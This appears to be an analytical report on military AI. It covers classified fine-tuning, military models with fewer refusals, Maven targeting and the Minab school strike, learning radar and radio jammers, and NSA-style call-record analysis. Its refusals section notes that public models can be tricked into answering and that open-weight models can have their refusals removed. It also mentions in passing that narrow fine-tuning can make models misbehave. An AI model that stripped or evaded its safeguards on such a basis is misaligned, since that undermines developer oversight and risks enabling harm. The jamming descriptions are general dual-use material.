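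Specialised training is most likely to beat frontier models on inputs they handle badly. In chess, QUEEN outplayed general models about a thousand times its size. Radar and sonar recordings are therefore good candidates for a military to train on. Intelligence reports written in ordinary English are poor candidates, because a general model can already read them and training mostly adds facts that it could have looked up.

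### An illustrative break-even

A military version also falls behind while it stays unchanged. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one capabilities index, and in September 2026 it found that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year. A version frozen for six months loses about 7 points relative to the best score. It stays ahead on the agency's task only if classified training is worth more than that on the task.

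The comparison requires converting index points into points on a particular task. Suppose an agency tests how well models judge which intercepted messages matter, and each index point corresponds to 0.8 percentage points on this test. General progress then adds about 0.93 percentage points a month. Suppose also that letting a model read related classified files adds 7 percentage points, and training it on them adds another 3. These numbers are invented, apart from Epoch AI's trend.

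The table compares a military version that has both advantages with the newest general model, which may or may not be able to read the files.

| Age of the military version's underlying model | Lead over the newest model without the files | Lead over the newest model that can read the files |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 6 months | 4.4 points | −2.6 points |
| 9 months | 1.6 points | −5.4 points |
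| 12 months | −1.2 points | −8.2 points |

The military version stays ahead of a company's public model for almost eleven months. But after just over three months, the agency would do better to switch to the newest general model and give it access to the files. Most of the state's lead in this example comes from having the files, and it can keep that part of the lead without training a model.

The result depends heavily on the task. If general progress doesn't help with a certain type of radar signal, the conversion rate is close to zero and a specialised model could stay ahead for years. If training adds 20 points instead of 3, the agency could keep the same version for almost two years before a newer model with the files overtook it. The example leaves out the cost of training, the time needed to check each new version, and the possibility that narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave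 in unrelated ways.

The Pentagon seems to understand the drawbacks of falling behind. Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that "every month this industry changes", perhaps every week. An agency that wants the newest models trained on classified data would have to repeat the training often, which is easier if it keeps its data labelled and its tests ready.

### Fewer refusals

A military can also use capabilities the public can't without training a model on classified data. Companies train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, and they often add classifiers, programs that check questions and answers and can block them. A customer with a less restricted version can use abilities that these safeguards block in the public version.

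Militaries and intelligence agencies have ordinary reasons to want models that refuse fewer requests. An officer's question about how much explosive would destroy a bridge can look exactly like a terrorist's. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it advertised that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

The Pentagon seems to have wanted something similar from OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that asks for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't include it. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later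 said to disregard this because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI agreed.

In February, OpenAI wrote that it would not give the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off" and would keep control of its safeguards. It also claimed that other AI companies had reduced or removed theirs for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It didn't name the companies, and it was defending its own deal at the time.

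Removing a model's refusals can look like a large gain in ability even when the model has learned nothing new. Suppose the public version of a model answers 40 of an officer's 100 questions about weapons and gets 36 right, while a military version of the same model answers all 100 and gets 90 right. The officer gets two and a half times as many correct answers, but both versions are right 90% of the time when they answer.

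This lead comes from being allowed to use a skill that the company already had. The company's own staff can use a model before adding the safeguards, as OpenAI's testers did when they measured how well GPT-6 Astra writes exploits. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't give it new skills, so a model that can't tell a T-72 tank from a T-90 still won't be able to.

A military whose models refuse fewer requests may also find that advantage hard to keep. Other people can sometimes trick a public model into answering, or download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. If open-weight models are about three months behind the best public ones, the advantage may not last much longer than that. The exception is when the military can use the answers in a way others can't, such as against a network it has already entered.

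Lifting a model's restrictions could eventually lead to greater skill, though. Officers who use an unrestricted model every day will learn which requests work, and their corrections could become training data that no company has. To find out whether its version has become more capable, the Pentagon would have to compare it with the company's own unrestricted model, because a comparison with public ChatGPT would mostly measure how often ChatGPT refuses.

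## Connecting AI to weapons: targeting speed and combat data

Even a language model that answers every question can't detect a missile launcher or fire at one on its own. The US military gets those abilities by connecting models to its sensors and weapons, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. No civilian laboratory has an equivalent, because none has the weapons or the legal authority to use them. It's less clear how much of the resulting capability comes from AI.

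### From data feed to strike

The Maven Smart System puts information from many sources on one digital map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The table shows how a target moves through the system, based on descriptions from CSIS and Probasco.

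| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Combines video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Choose which data to look at |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around each possible target | Nothing until the boxes appear |
| Validation | Queues the detections for review | Accept or reject the labels, and decide which objects are lawful targets |
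| Choice of weapon | Ranks available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Strike order | Carries the request up the chain of command and the order back down | Approve or refuse the strike |
| Assessment | Shows video of the result and stores damage reports | Judge what the strike hit |

Image-recognition models detect the targets. Ranking aircraft by distance and fuel may need little more than arithmetic, and ordinary office software can pass a request to a commander. Language models came later and let analysts ask questions in plain English, search documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. They don't find the targets in the imagery, as Manson explains in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

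People do less of the targeting work than they used to. Manson told Hendrix that the system's creators counted six points in their decision cycle where a person was involved, and that in 2023 and 2024 computers were taking over at three of them. A commander still made the final decision to strike, but Pentagon policy doesn't strictly require this. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson thinks implies something closer to supervision.

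### How good the performance figures are

The best-known figure comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps, with about 20 people, had matched the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS quotes this. In May 2025, NGA's director said the corps had matched and even exceeded the older cell, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). All three accounts seem to describe the same achievement, and none explains how performance was measured.

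The comparison also favors AI. The corps fired at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war using older networks. The 20 people presumably don't include the engineers, from perhaps as many as 70 companies, who built and maintain the software. Even so, a hundredfold difference in staff is large enough that some of it is probably real.

Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split that work evenly, with one person per decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. This is a goal that nobody has reported achieving.

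US forces hit 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the Iran war. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but CSIS doesn't explain the baseline. Manson pointed out to Hendrix that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so planners could have prepared much of the first day's list in advance. The pace then fell and averaged roughly 300 targets a day, based on the total of about 13,000 by 9 April.

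By July, the US was running out of targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Pentagon and the White House that the list "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Faster targeting is a military advantage, but it had not won the war by November, when Iran was still attacking US forces.

The claim about language models is the weakest of the three. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the gains multiply, a job that once took ten hours would take an hour with image recognition and 12 minutes with both. CSIS, which relays the claim, doesn't say which part of the work the official meant or whether anyone had timed it.

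### What the connections add and what the model adds

In March 2026, Drew Cukor, Project Maven's former chief, estimated that before these tools, analysts spent about 97% of their time getting the data together and only 3% analysing it. The figures are a rough recollection from someone whose reputation is tied to the project, but they help separate the two contributions.

Suppose a job took 97 hours of data gathering and 3 hours of analysis. A perfect AI model that did the analysis instantly, but had no connection to the data, would reduce the total from 100 hours to 97. Software that cut the gathering to one hour, without any AI, would reduce the total to 4 hours, and adding the perfect model would reduce it to one.

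The model saves three hours in both cases, but this cuts the time by only 3% without the connections, whereas with them it makes the work four times faster. So the official's fivefold claim could be true even though most of the time saved came from connecting databases. A better model also becomes more valuable once a military has connected them.

The military can apparently change the model without rebuilding everything else. Claude was the first frontier model in the Maven Smart System, but the government has also said in a lawsuit that it used xAI's Grok to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). The government was defending Elon Musk's data centre in the lawsuit, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance. Emil Michael said, however, that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of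 work and that he couldn't simply turn on a few others.

The sensors, software and weapons don't have to belong to the same country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American soldiers in Europe used Maven to find Russian forces and passed the locations to the Ukrainians, who sometimes fired within seconds. The Americans called these locations "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. The United States supplied the sensors and software, while Ukraine supplied the weapons and decided whether to fire.

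Probasco suggests that building the system was perhaps more an organisational feat than a technical one. Developers worked in 90-day cycles and tried each version with soldiers in exercises, some of which ended with live fire. A frontier AI company could write similar software, as the company Palantir did, but without an army it couldn't test the software with soldiers or find out where it failed. The military therefore has a lead in using such software and probably in making it reliable, though companies could have built it first.

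### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are higher. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 dead, and Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

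President Trump initially disputed that the United States was responsible, but a preliminary military investigation found that it was. Accounts of the cause differ:

- **An error on the target list.** The Washington Post's sources thought this was the probable cause, in a March story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried. US intelligence apparently still listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.
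- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored this for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.
- **Failures going back years.** An official quoted by Egypt Independent described several layers of possible mistakes.
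- **Over-reliance on AI.** O'Connor lists this among the causes in press reports that cite US officials.

These explanations could all be true. An old record might have listed the school as a base, and people working through hundreds of targets might have dismissed a warning they had seen many times that day. But if CNN's sources are right, the software correctly flagged the problem and people overrode it, which is almost the opposite of trusting a machine too much. Nothing published shows whether an AI model recommended the school as a target.

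A more capable language model could have helped only if it had newer information about the building and someone had asked it to check. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by releasing its investigators' findings. The investigators gave them to Central Command in April, and the official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to further inquiries. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

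### Learning systems inside weapons

In the Maven Smart System, AI helps people choose targets. Militaries are also putting AI into aircraft, boats and drones. The most advanced public example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for experiments. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in April 2024 that AI had flown it in simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, but didn't say which aircraft won. Engineers had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to its flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots were on board but didn't have to take over during the dogfights.

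The flying skill had come largely from companies. In a DARPA contest in 2020, a program from a small firm called Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulator. It had learned by reinforcement learning, practising repeatedly and adjusting its behaviour to earn a higher score. It needed no secret combat recordings, and the simulator gave it perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real fighter has. Moving from the simulator to the X-62A took a real aircraft, a test range and permission to let software fly close to another plane at high speed, and only a state could easily provide all three.

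The drones in Ukraine use much simpler AI. With terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the screen, and software then steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Following a target that a person has already chosen is far easier than finding one, so a small, cheap computer is enough.

Drones that pick their own targets are less reliable. Matviyuk, from the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. Manson says in the podcast with Bateman that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the US drones covered in her book, partly because it was hard to fit the software to many different vehicles. In one test, a boat switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it. It turned and capsized the towing boat, leaving the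 captain in the water.

### Does the lead go to the country at war?

The United States is better funded but isn't ahead in all of this. It has sent early versions of its autonomous weapons to Ukraine to find out how well they work against an enemy that is trying to defeat them, which a test range can't easily provide. Manson estimated that Ukraine and Russia would each produce about four million drones in 2026. Many of their flights record what the camera saw and whether the drone hit anything.

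A Ukrainian non-profit system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video by late 2024, its founder told Reuters. Ukraine has since begun to share its data from the war. Developers can train AI on it through the Brave1 Dataroom, a project with Palantir, and in January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train their models on it too.

Sharing the data reduces Ukraine's lead over its partners. In return, Ukraine gets better software and closer alliances, which probably matter more to a country fighting for survival. It can also keep an advantage after sharing, because it collects new data every day, and a partner that trains its models on months-old videos will miss newer camouflage. However, Russia collects data from the same battlefield, so Ukraine may be ahead of the Pentagon in some kinds of drone warfare but not ahead of Russia.

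Combat data also has weaknesses. A drone that loses its radio link usually stops sending video, so the archive probably contains too few of the failures that engineers most need to study. The archive also covers only one war. Detectors trained in Afghanistan did badly in the Philippines, so years of video from Ukrainian fields may be of little help in recognising ships near Taiwan.

Since February the United States, the best-funded force, has also been at war, and it has struck more than 13,000 targets. Its software can learn from a strike only if someone later finds out what was hit and records the answer. This is the last step in the table above, and the one a military in a hurry is most likely to skip. A smaller force that records every hit and miss could learn more from 1,000 strikes than a larger force that skips this step learns from 13,000.

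### Separating the system from the model

The Pentagon could test whether its lead comes from newer language models or better-connected tools by replaying recorded sensor data from an exercise in which it already knows the right answers. Four similar teams would do the same targeting job. Two would use the Maven Smart System, one with the newest language model and one with a model from a year earlier. The other two would use the same pair of models with the older, disconnected tools. Testers would count how many real targets each team found per hour and how many protected sites it wrongly approved as targets.

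If the connected teams did far better than the disconnected ones, and the age of the model made little difference, the lead would come from the system. If the newest model made a large difference even with the old tools, the lead would belong mainly to the AI companies. If teams made large gains only when they had both the newest model and the connections, that would support the combination view.

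The Pentagon replaced Claude during a war, which was a crude version of this test. If it recorded how long targeting took and how many mistakes people caught before and after the change, it may already have much of the answer.

NATO allies could provide another comparison, because they also use the Maven Smart System, presumably with fewer American data feeds. If an allied headquarters did as well as an American one, secret feeds would matter less than the software, which Palantir can sell to other countries.

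## Electronic warfare: learning systems that jam radar and radio

Object detectors and command software have civilian equivalents, but no ordinary business needs to jam an air-defence radar. Electronic warfare is therefore a good test of the claim that some military domains have no civilian counterpart. If the claim is true anywhere, states should have a clear lead in jammers that learn to defeat unfamiliar equipment.

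A radar detects echoes of its own pulses, while a radio receives someone else's transmissions. Radio jammers overpower the transmission, and radar jammers try to make the echo misleading (Haigh, 2026, *Cognitive RF Systems*). For example, an aircraft might send back a delayed copy of a radar's pulse to appear farther away than it is.

### Why libraries of known radars are no longer enough

Identifying a radar used to be a "memory game", according to *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023). A receiver on an aircraft measures a signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and how often they repeat. It then compares these measurements with a library of known radars that analysts have built from earlier encounters. If it finds a match, the aircraft can warn the pilot and transmit a jamming response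 that engineers have already prepared.

This works as long as radar signals rarely change. Hardware largely fixed the signals of older radars, but newer, software-defined radars can change their waveforms within seconds, or even from one pulse to the next, and some of their signals look like random noise. They can therefore transmit signals that are missing from the library because nobody has recorded them.

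After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American F-35 pilots flying near NATO's eastern border knew that a Russian-made SA-20 air-defence system was in the area, but their aircraft didn't identify it. Their commander thought the system might be using a "war reserve mode that we haven't seen before" (Trevithick, 2026, *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*). The F-35 flagged the signal, and staff on the ground updated the aircraft's library of known signals.

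Such updates took the US Air Force at least several weeks, and sometimes years, when Vedula and colleagues studied the process. They concluded that the Air Force needed to respond to the most advanced threats within seconds or minutes.

### How a learning jammer works

An adaptive system adjusts to variations that its engineers anticipated. A cognitive system also learns during use, by repeating a loop:

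1. **Sense.** Record the signals in the area.
2. **Classify.** Estimate what is sending each signal and what it is doing, even if the library has no match.
3. **Choose.** Pick a jamming technique.
4. **Infer the effect.** Compare what the radar or radio does next with what it should do if the jamming worked.
5. **Update.** Revise the estimate of how well that technique works, and start again.

Mathematicians call this kind of choosing and updating a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates. Trying them all wastes money on bad ones, but settling on one too early could mean missing the best.

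In *Jamming Bandits*, Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014) treated each combination of signal type, power and pulse timing as a slot machine. The reward was the number of errors the jammer caused beyond a set target, divided by the power it used. They proved that against a radio that always transmits the same way, the jammer's average reward approaches the best possible.

Here is an invented example with three techniques and 12 tries so far. One standard rule gives each technique the score

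average success + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of tries and *n* is the number of tries of that technique. The second term is a bonus for techniques that the jammer has rarely tried.

| Technique | Tries | Successes | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise on one channel | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Short bursts on one channel | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
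| Weaker noise on every channel | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 2.08 |

The jammer tries the third technique next, because it has done as well as the first in far fewer tries. As the tries add up, the bonuses shrink relative to the averages, and the jammer comes to favor the most successful technique.

Real jammers have many more options and little time to learn. According to Haigh, a single transceiver can have more than 1,000 adjustable settings, and bandit learning can become slow as the number of options grows, according to *Linear Jamming Bandits* (2022). A radar might also use a rare mode to guide a missile to the aircraft before the jammer can observe that mode a second time. Haigh suggests training a large neural network before the mission and retraining only a small final part of it in flight, which is fast and needs very few examples.

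### The jammer can't see whether it worked

Jamming takes effect inside the enemy's receiver, which the jammer can't observe, so the "successes" in the table are guesses.

The jammer that Amuru and colleagues designed listens for the short messages a receiver sends to confirm that data arrived or report that it didn't. Many civilian networks send these, but a military radio could hide them or do without them. A radar sends no such messages. John Tranquilli, an engineer at BAE Systems, said in Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* (2017) that the company's software infers the jamming's effect from what a radar physically has to do to perform its task. For instance, a radar guiding a missile has to keep track of its target. If its beam moves away, the jamming may have worked, or the crew may have found a better target.

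A jammer learns much more slowly when it can't reliably tell whether its jamming worked. Suppose one technique works 60% of the time and another works 20% of the time. With perfect feedback, the expected gap between their success rates would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, after about ten tries of each. But suppose the jammer sees signs of success 80% of the time when it succeeds and 30% of the time when it fails. The techniques then appear to work 60% and 40% of the time, and reaching the same threshold takes about 48 tries of each.

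Misleading feedback is worse. Suppose a third technique makes the enemy's radios switch to a channel that the jammer isn't monitoring. The old channel goes quiet and the jammer records a success, although the enemy is still talking on the new one. More tries would only make the algorithm more confident, wrongly, that the technique works.

The enemy can also learn. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) models a jammer that gets its feedback one step late. Aggressive jamming disrupts more messages but is easier to detect, and once the radio detects it and changes channel, the jammer has to spend time finding it again. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a radio that learns to avoid a jammer whose settings it can't observe. When both sides learn, the reward for a given action keeps changing, so a guarantee that assumes an unchanging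 radio no longer applies.

### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA began working on cognitive electronic warfare in 2010, according to Defense News. Its Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) program targeted radio communications, and its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) program targeted radar.

BLADE was meant to replace months of laboratory work with a system that could work in the field to detect a new radio threat, devise a countermeasure and assess the damage. According to DARPA's *BLADE* page, the system would measure its success by "over-the-air observable changes in the threat". Lockheed Martin developed the learning software, and Raytheon supplied the jamming equipment.

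The companies demonstrated the system in February 2016 on a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, at a government test site. The test used signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links. Lockheed Martin (2016) said that BLADE countered advanced threats "in minutes, not months". Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes for DARPA, told Defense News that the test was successful and that the system had started with almost no information about the radios. He declined to give the success rate or say which armed service would take over the work.

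"Minutes, not months" compares the flight with the old laboratory process. It doesn't measure how many radios kept working, or how well an ordinary jammer would have done against them. Those figures probably exist, because Lockheed Martin described the test signals as "instrumented". The organisers could presumably measure the effect at the receiving end, which a jammer in a war can't do.

ARC's task, countering unknown radars in real time, was harder. BAE Systems won the first part of a $34.9 million, five-year project, according to the company's *Revolutionary Electronic Warfare Technology to Detect and Counter Emerging Radar Threats* (2013), and a team from Leidos and Harris worked on a rival version. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016) reports that BAE's system went through thousands of tests against radar simulators in the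 second phase. Tilghman then planned a flight for 2018 against radars for which the system had no prepared response.

There appears to be no public account of how that flight went, or whether it took place. A U.S. Navy budget document scheduled a contract for early 2019 to develop ARC for the ALQ-214, a jammer on F/A-18 fighters. So the Navy thought the technology was worth pursuing, but a planned contract isn't evidence that it worked in combat conditions.

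The US Air Force's scientific advisory board was cautious about cognitive electronic warfare. In December 2016 its chair, Werner Dahm, called it the "Holy Grail", according to C4ISRNet's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016). Dahm said that simpler adaptive systems offered surprisingly large benefits and were "no kidding" achievable. His caution is compatible with the BLADE flight ten months earlier, because BLADE had jammed radios at a test site, while Dahm was describing a system that could enter enemy territory knowing nothing about the equipment there and quickly find a way to defeat it.

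### What was in use or on trial by 2026

Almost ten years later, Trevithick also used the phrase "holy grail" for a system that updates itself during a mission. Trevithick was discussing Project Overwatch, in which Lockheed Martin tested an AI model on an F-35. During a flight, the model helped identify signals that the aircraft's normal system couldn't clearly identify. Engineers then labelled the new signals, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. It is unknown how long the whole process took. The model still needed people to help it learn on the ground, and it identified radars but didn't jam them.

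Other American tests covered other parts of the loop. Raytheon flew an AI-equipped radar warning receiver on an F-16 and expected the military to start buying it in early 2025, according to Defense and Munitions. In a July 2026 test by L3Harris (2026), lead drones detected and characterised unknown threats, and software then steered the drones behind them along a safe route without human input. Neither company said its system had learned a new jamming technique in flight.

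The budget also suggests that the Air Force still depends on libraries. For the 2027 financial year, it requested $50.5 million for cognitive electromagnetic warfare, up from $23.9 million, according to the Department of the Air Force's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026). It requested $73.5 million for the programme that updates electronic warfare systems in the traditional way. The Air Force still had to compare possible approaches for the cognitive programme and hoped to make it a formal acquisition programme by 2028, according to HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare*.

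In December 2026 William Bailey, the Air Force's acting acquisition chief, was still asking companies for cognitive algorithms that were "testable and explainable". *‘Integration is harder than invention’* (Harper 2026) also quotes him on the difficulty of connecting hardware and software of many different ages. An air force with a dependable learning jammer in wide service would have less reason to ask for such algorithms, though a secret programme could be further along.

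Evidence about other countries is thinner. The SA-20 incident suggests that Russia keeps some radar signals in reserve, which requires secrecy but no AI. Chinese researchers publish many papers on jammers that learn, but the papers alone don't show that a working jammer exists.

In Ukraine, both sides have found simpler answers to jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable and need no radio link, while others use terminal guidance to finish an attack after losing theirs. People also do much of the adapting by noticing that a frequency no longer works and switching to another. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reports that the chief expects the advantage to go to whichever system has more data and interprets it better. The remark was about war in general, but if it also applies to jamming, Russia and Ukraine may know more about each other's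 current radios than the United States does.

### Does this domain have a civilian counterpart?

Civilians also use and develop methods needed for electronic warfare. Wi-Fi routers that share channels with weather radar must listen for radar pulses and switch channels if they detect any. In some places, mobile networks and other civilian users also share spectrum with military radar, which requires software that can tell signals apart. University researchers have released free collections of radio signals for training such software, and they publish algorithms for both jamming and avoiding it. The Defense Science Board's *21st Century Military Operations in a Complex Electromagnetic Environment* found that high-end electronic components once limited to a few large countries' defence industries were available worldwide.

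Civilian systems rarely face an opponent that is trying to defeat them, though. Haigh writes that cognitive radio and radar "handle adversity", while cognitive electronic warfare "handles adversaries". Devices crowding a Wi-Fi channel, for example, don't change their behaviour to fool the router.

States also have recordings of enemy equipment that civilians lack. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), an academic study of attacks on cognitive radar, used simulated signals because real military data is classified. Simulated signals are a poor substitute if small differences from real ones matter, and SwRI's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* warns that models working directly on raw signals are very sensitive to changes in hardware and surroundings. The same problem, known as domain shift, made Maven's detectors fail in new landscapes. The military shares little of what it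 knows about this problem. The draft of the U.S. Air Force's *2026 EWA Conference Program* (2026) restricts access even to a talk on generating synthetic data.

The military still faces obstacles despite having secret recordings. Vedula and colleagues found that good labelled data was scarce even for the US Air Force, and that the full use of AI in this field was "in its infancy". Commercial methods that worked well for recognising faces needed much more development before they could handle radar signals.

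Testing is another barrier for companies. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most commercial firms couldn't get access to ranges with realistic conditions. US law also bans private companies and individuals from operating jammers, so a start-up can't test one over a city.

Frontier AI companies have little direct involvement in this work. A jammer may have to decide in less than a millisecond, using a small onboard computer with no connection to a data centre, and today's largest language models can't do that. These models could still help engineers design techniques and write software between missions. Defence companies are much more involved. They built both DARPA systems, and in 2026 the German AI company Helsing unveiled an uncrewed aircraft for electronic attack, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Electronic attack drone unveiled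 by Helsing*. A state lead here would depend on contractors' skills as well as the state's recordings, test ranges and legal powers.

Success could also make old recordings less valuable. A jammer that could defeat any unfamiliar radar within seconds wouldn't need a library of past encounters, so a newcomer with good algorithms could catch up. Vedula and colleagues expect libraries to remain useful, because cognitive systems still need them for training and work far better with good intelligence. Even a software-defined radar leaves faint traces of its hardware in its signal. Finding those traces takes sensitive receivers near the enemy, which states have and companies mostly don't.

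The claim that some domains have no civilian counterpart is only partly right for electronic warfare, because civilians have the methods but largely lack the conditions for making them work. It remains one of the areas where states are most likely to have a lead, although no published result shows that any state has a large one.

### How dangerous such a lead would be

A learning jammer is less dangerous in itself than many other military AI systems. It chooses frequencies, power levels and timings, which gives it no obvious way to copy itself or resist being switched off. Its main effect would be to change the balance between forces. An air force that could jam radars its rivals couldn't jam would be able to send bombers and missiles through defences that would otherwise stop them, and those weapons would cause most of the deaths.

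A learning jammer could still harm civilians directly, because they use the same airwaves. If its algorithm is rewarded only for silencing an enemy radio, and not penalized for disrupting civilian ones, it might choose a technique that also cuts off ambulances. A government could also use such a system against its own people. BLADE's test signals included mobile phones, and a jammer that quickly adapts to new phones and apps would be useful against protesters.

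The usual tests can't rule out such failures, because the system changes after it enters service. Haigh argues that testers should therefore check how the system learns, not just the model it starts with. In 2017 Joe Ottaviano, Lockheed Martin's director of electronic warfare, told Military Embedded Systems that defining success against highly adaptive radars was "our biggest challenge". Bailey's request in 2026 suggests that testing is still a problem.

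A lead in jamming may also be hard to keep once a military uses it, since each attack lets the enemy study the technique and change its radars. Militaries therefore have a reason to save their best techniques for a major war, as Russia seems to do with its radar signals. A rival that suspected an enemy was holding back such a technique might trust its own early-warning radars less in a crisis, and fast reactions between learning systems on both sides could raise the risk of escalation.

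## Signals intelligence and codebreaking

Signals intelligence tries to learn from an enemy's signals, while electronic warfare disrupts them. An agency has to intercept messages, break the encryption on some of them and work out which ones matter. AI can help with the last two jobs. Agencies have the advantage in sorting intercepted messages, because few companies have any. Codebreaking favours AI companies because it depends much more on mathematics, and they announced a series of mathematical results in late 2026.

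### Machine learning on intercepted traffic

Agencies collect far more calls than their linguists can listen to, so software has to pick out the ones a person should hear. Speech recognition turns calls into text that analysts can search. The NSA was already making rough transcripts of intercepted calls in the mid-2000s, according to leaked documents that The Intercept described in 2015. Machine translation then helps an analyst who doesn't speak the language decide whether to pass a call to someone who does.

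Speaker recognition software identifies people by their voices rather than by their words. A neural network converts a stretch of speech into a list of numbers, called a voiceprint. It is trained to produce similar voiceprints for the same person and different ones for different people. The software compares the voiceprint from each new call with a target's stored voiceprint and reports a match if the two are similar enough, so an agency can follow someone who keeps changing phones.

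Other software analyses who contacts whom, when and from where, rather than what people say. Analysts can trace contacts outwards from a suspect, but the number of people soon becomes unmanageable. If each person adds 40 new contacts, one suspect leads to 40 people, then 1,600, then 64,000. A model can rank those people by how closely their behaviour resembles that of known suspects.

The state's advantage varies between these tasks. Companies have plenty of speech to train on, and in November 2025 Meta released speech-recognition models covering more than 1,600 languages. An agency's own recordings probably still help a model transcribe bad phone lines and interpret code words. Records of who called whom across a whole foreign country are much harder to get, although that country's phone companies have them too.

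### SKYNET

The best public example of the NSA applying machine learning to call records is a programme called SKYNET. In 2015, The Intercept published slides about it that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The slides, from 2012, describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phone users in Pakistan.

The software analysed more than 80 features of each person's behaviour, such as where they travelled and how often they swapped SIM cards. It used a random forest, a method that trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The statistician Leo Breiman had published the method in 2001, so the NSA's advantage lay in its records.

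The analysts accepted that the software would miss half of the couriers. At that setting, one version wrongly flagged 0.18% of innocent people and a better one 0.008%. Even these small rates produce many false flags in a population of 55 million. The table assumes, for illustration, that 1,000 of those people were couriers.

| Version | False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Couriers found | Share of flagged people who are couriers |
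|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Better | 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 10% |

With only 100 couriers, about 1% of the people flagged by the better version would be couriers.

Even these figures may be too favourable. Ars Technica reported in 2016 that the NSA had tested SKYNET on 100,000 randomly chosen people and seven known couriers, training it on six of the couriers and testing whether it could find the seventh. Seven couriers are far too few to estimate reliably what share the software would find in general. If it found four of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 18% to 90%. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% means it flagged eight of the 100,000 ordinary people. Allowing for chance alone, the number of innocent people flagged across Pakistan could range from about 1,900 to 8,700.

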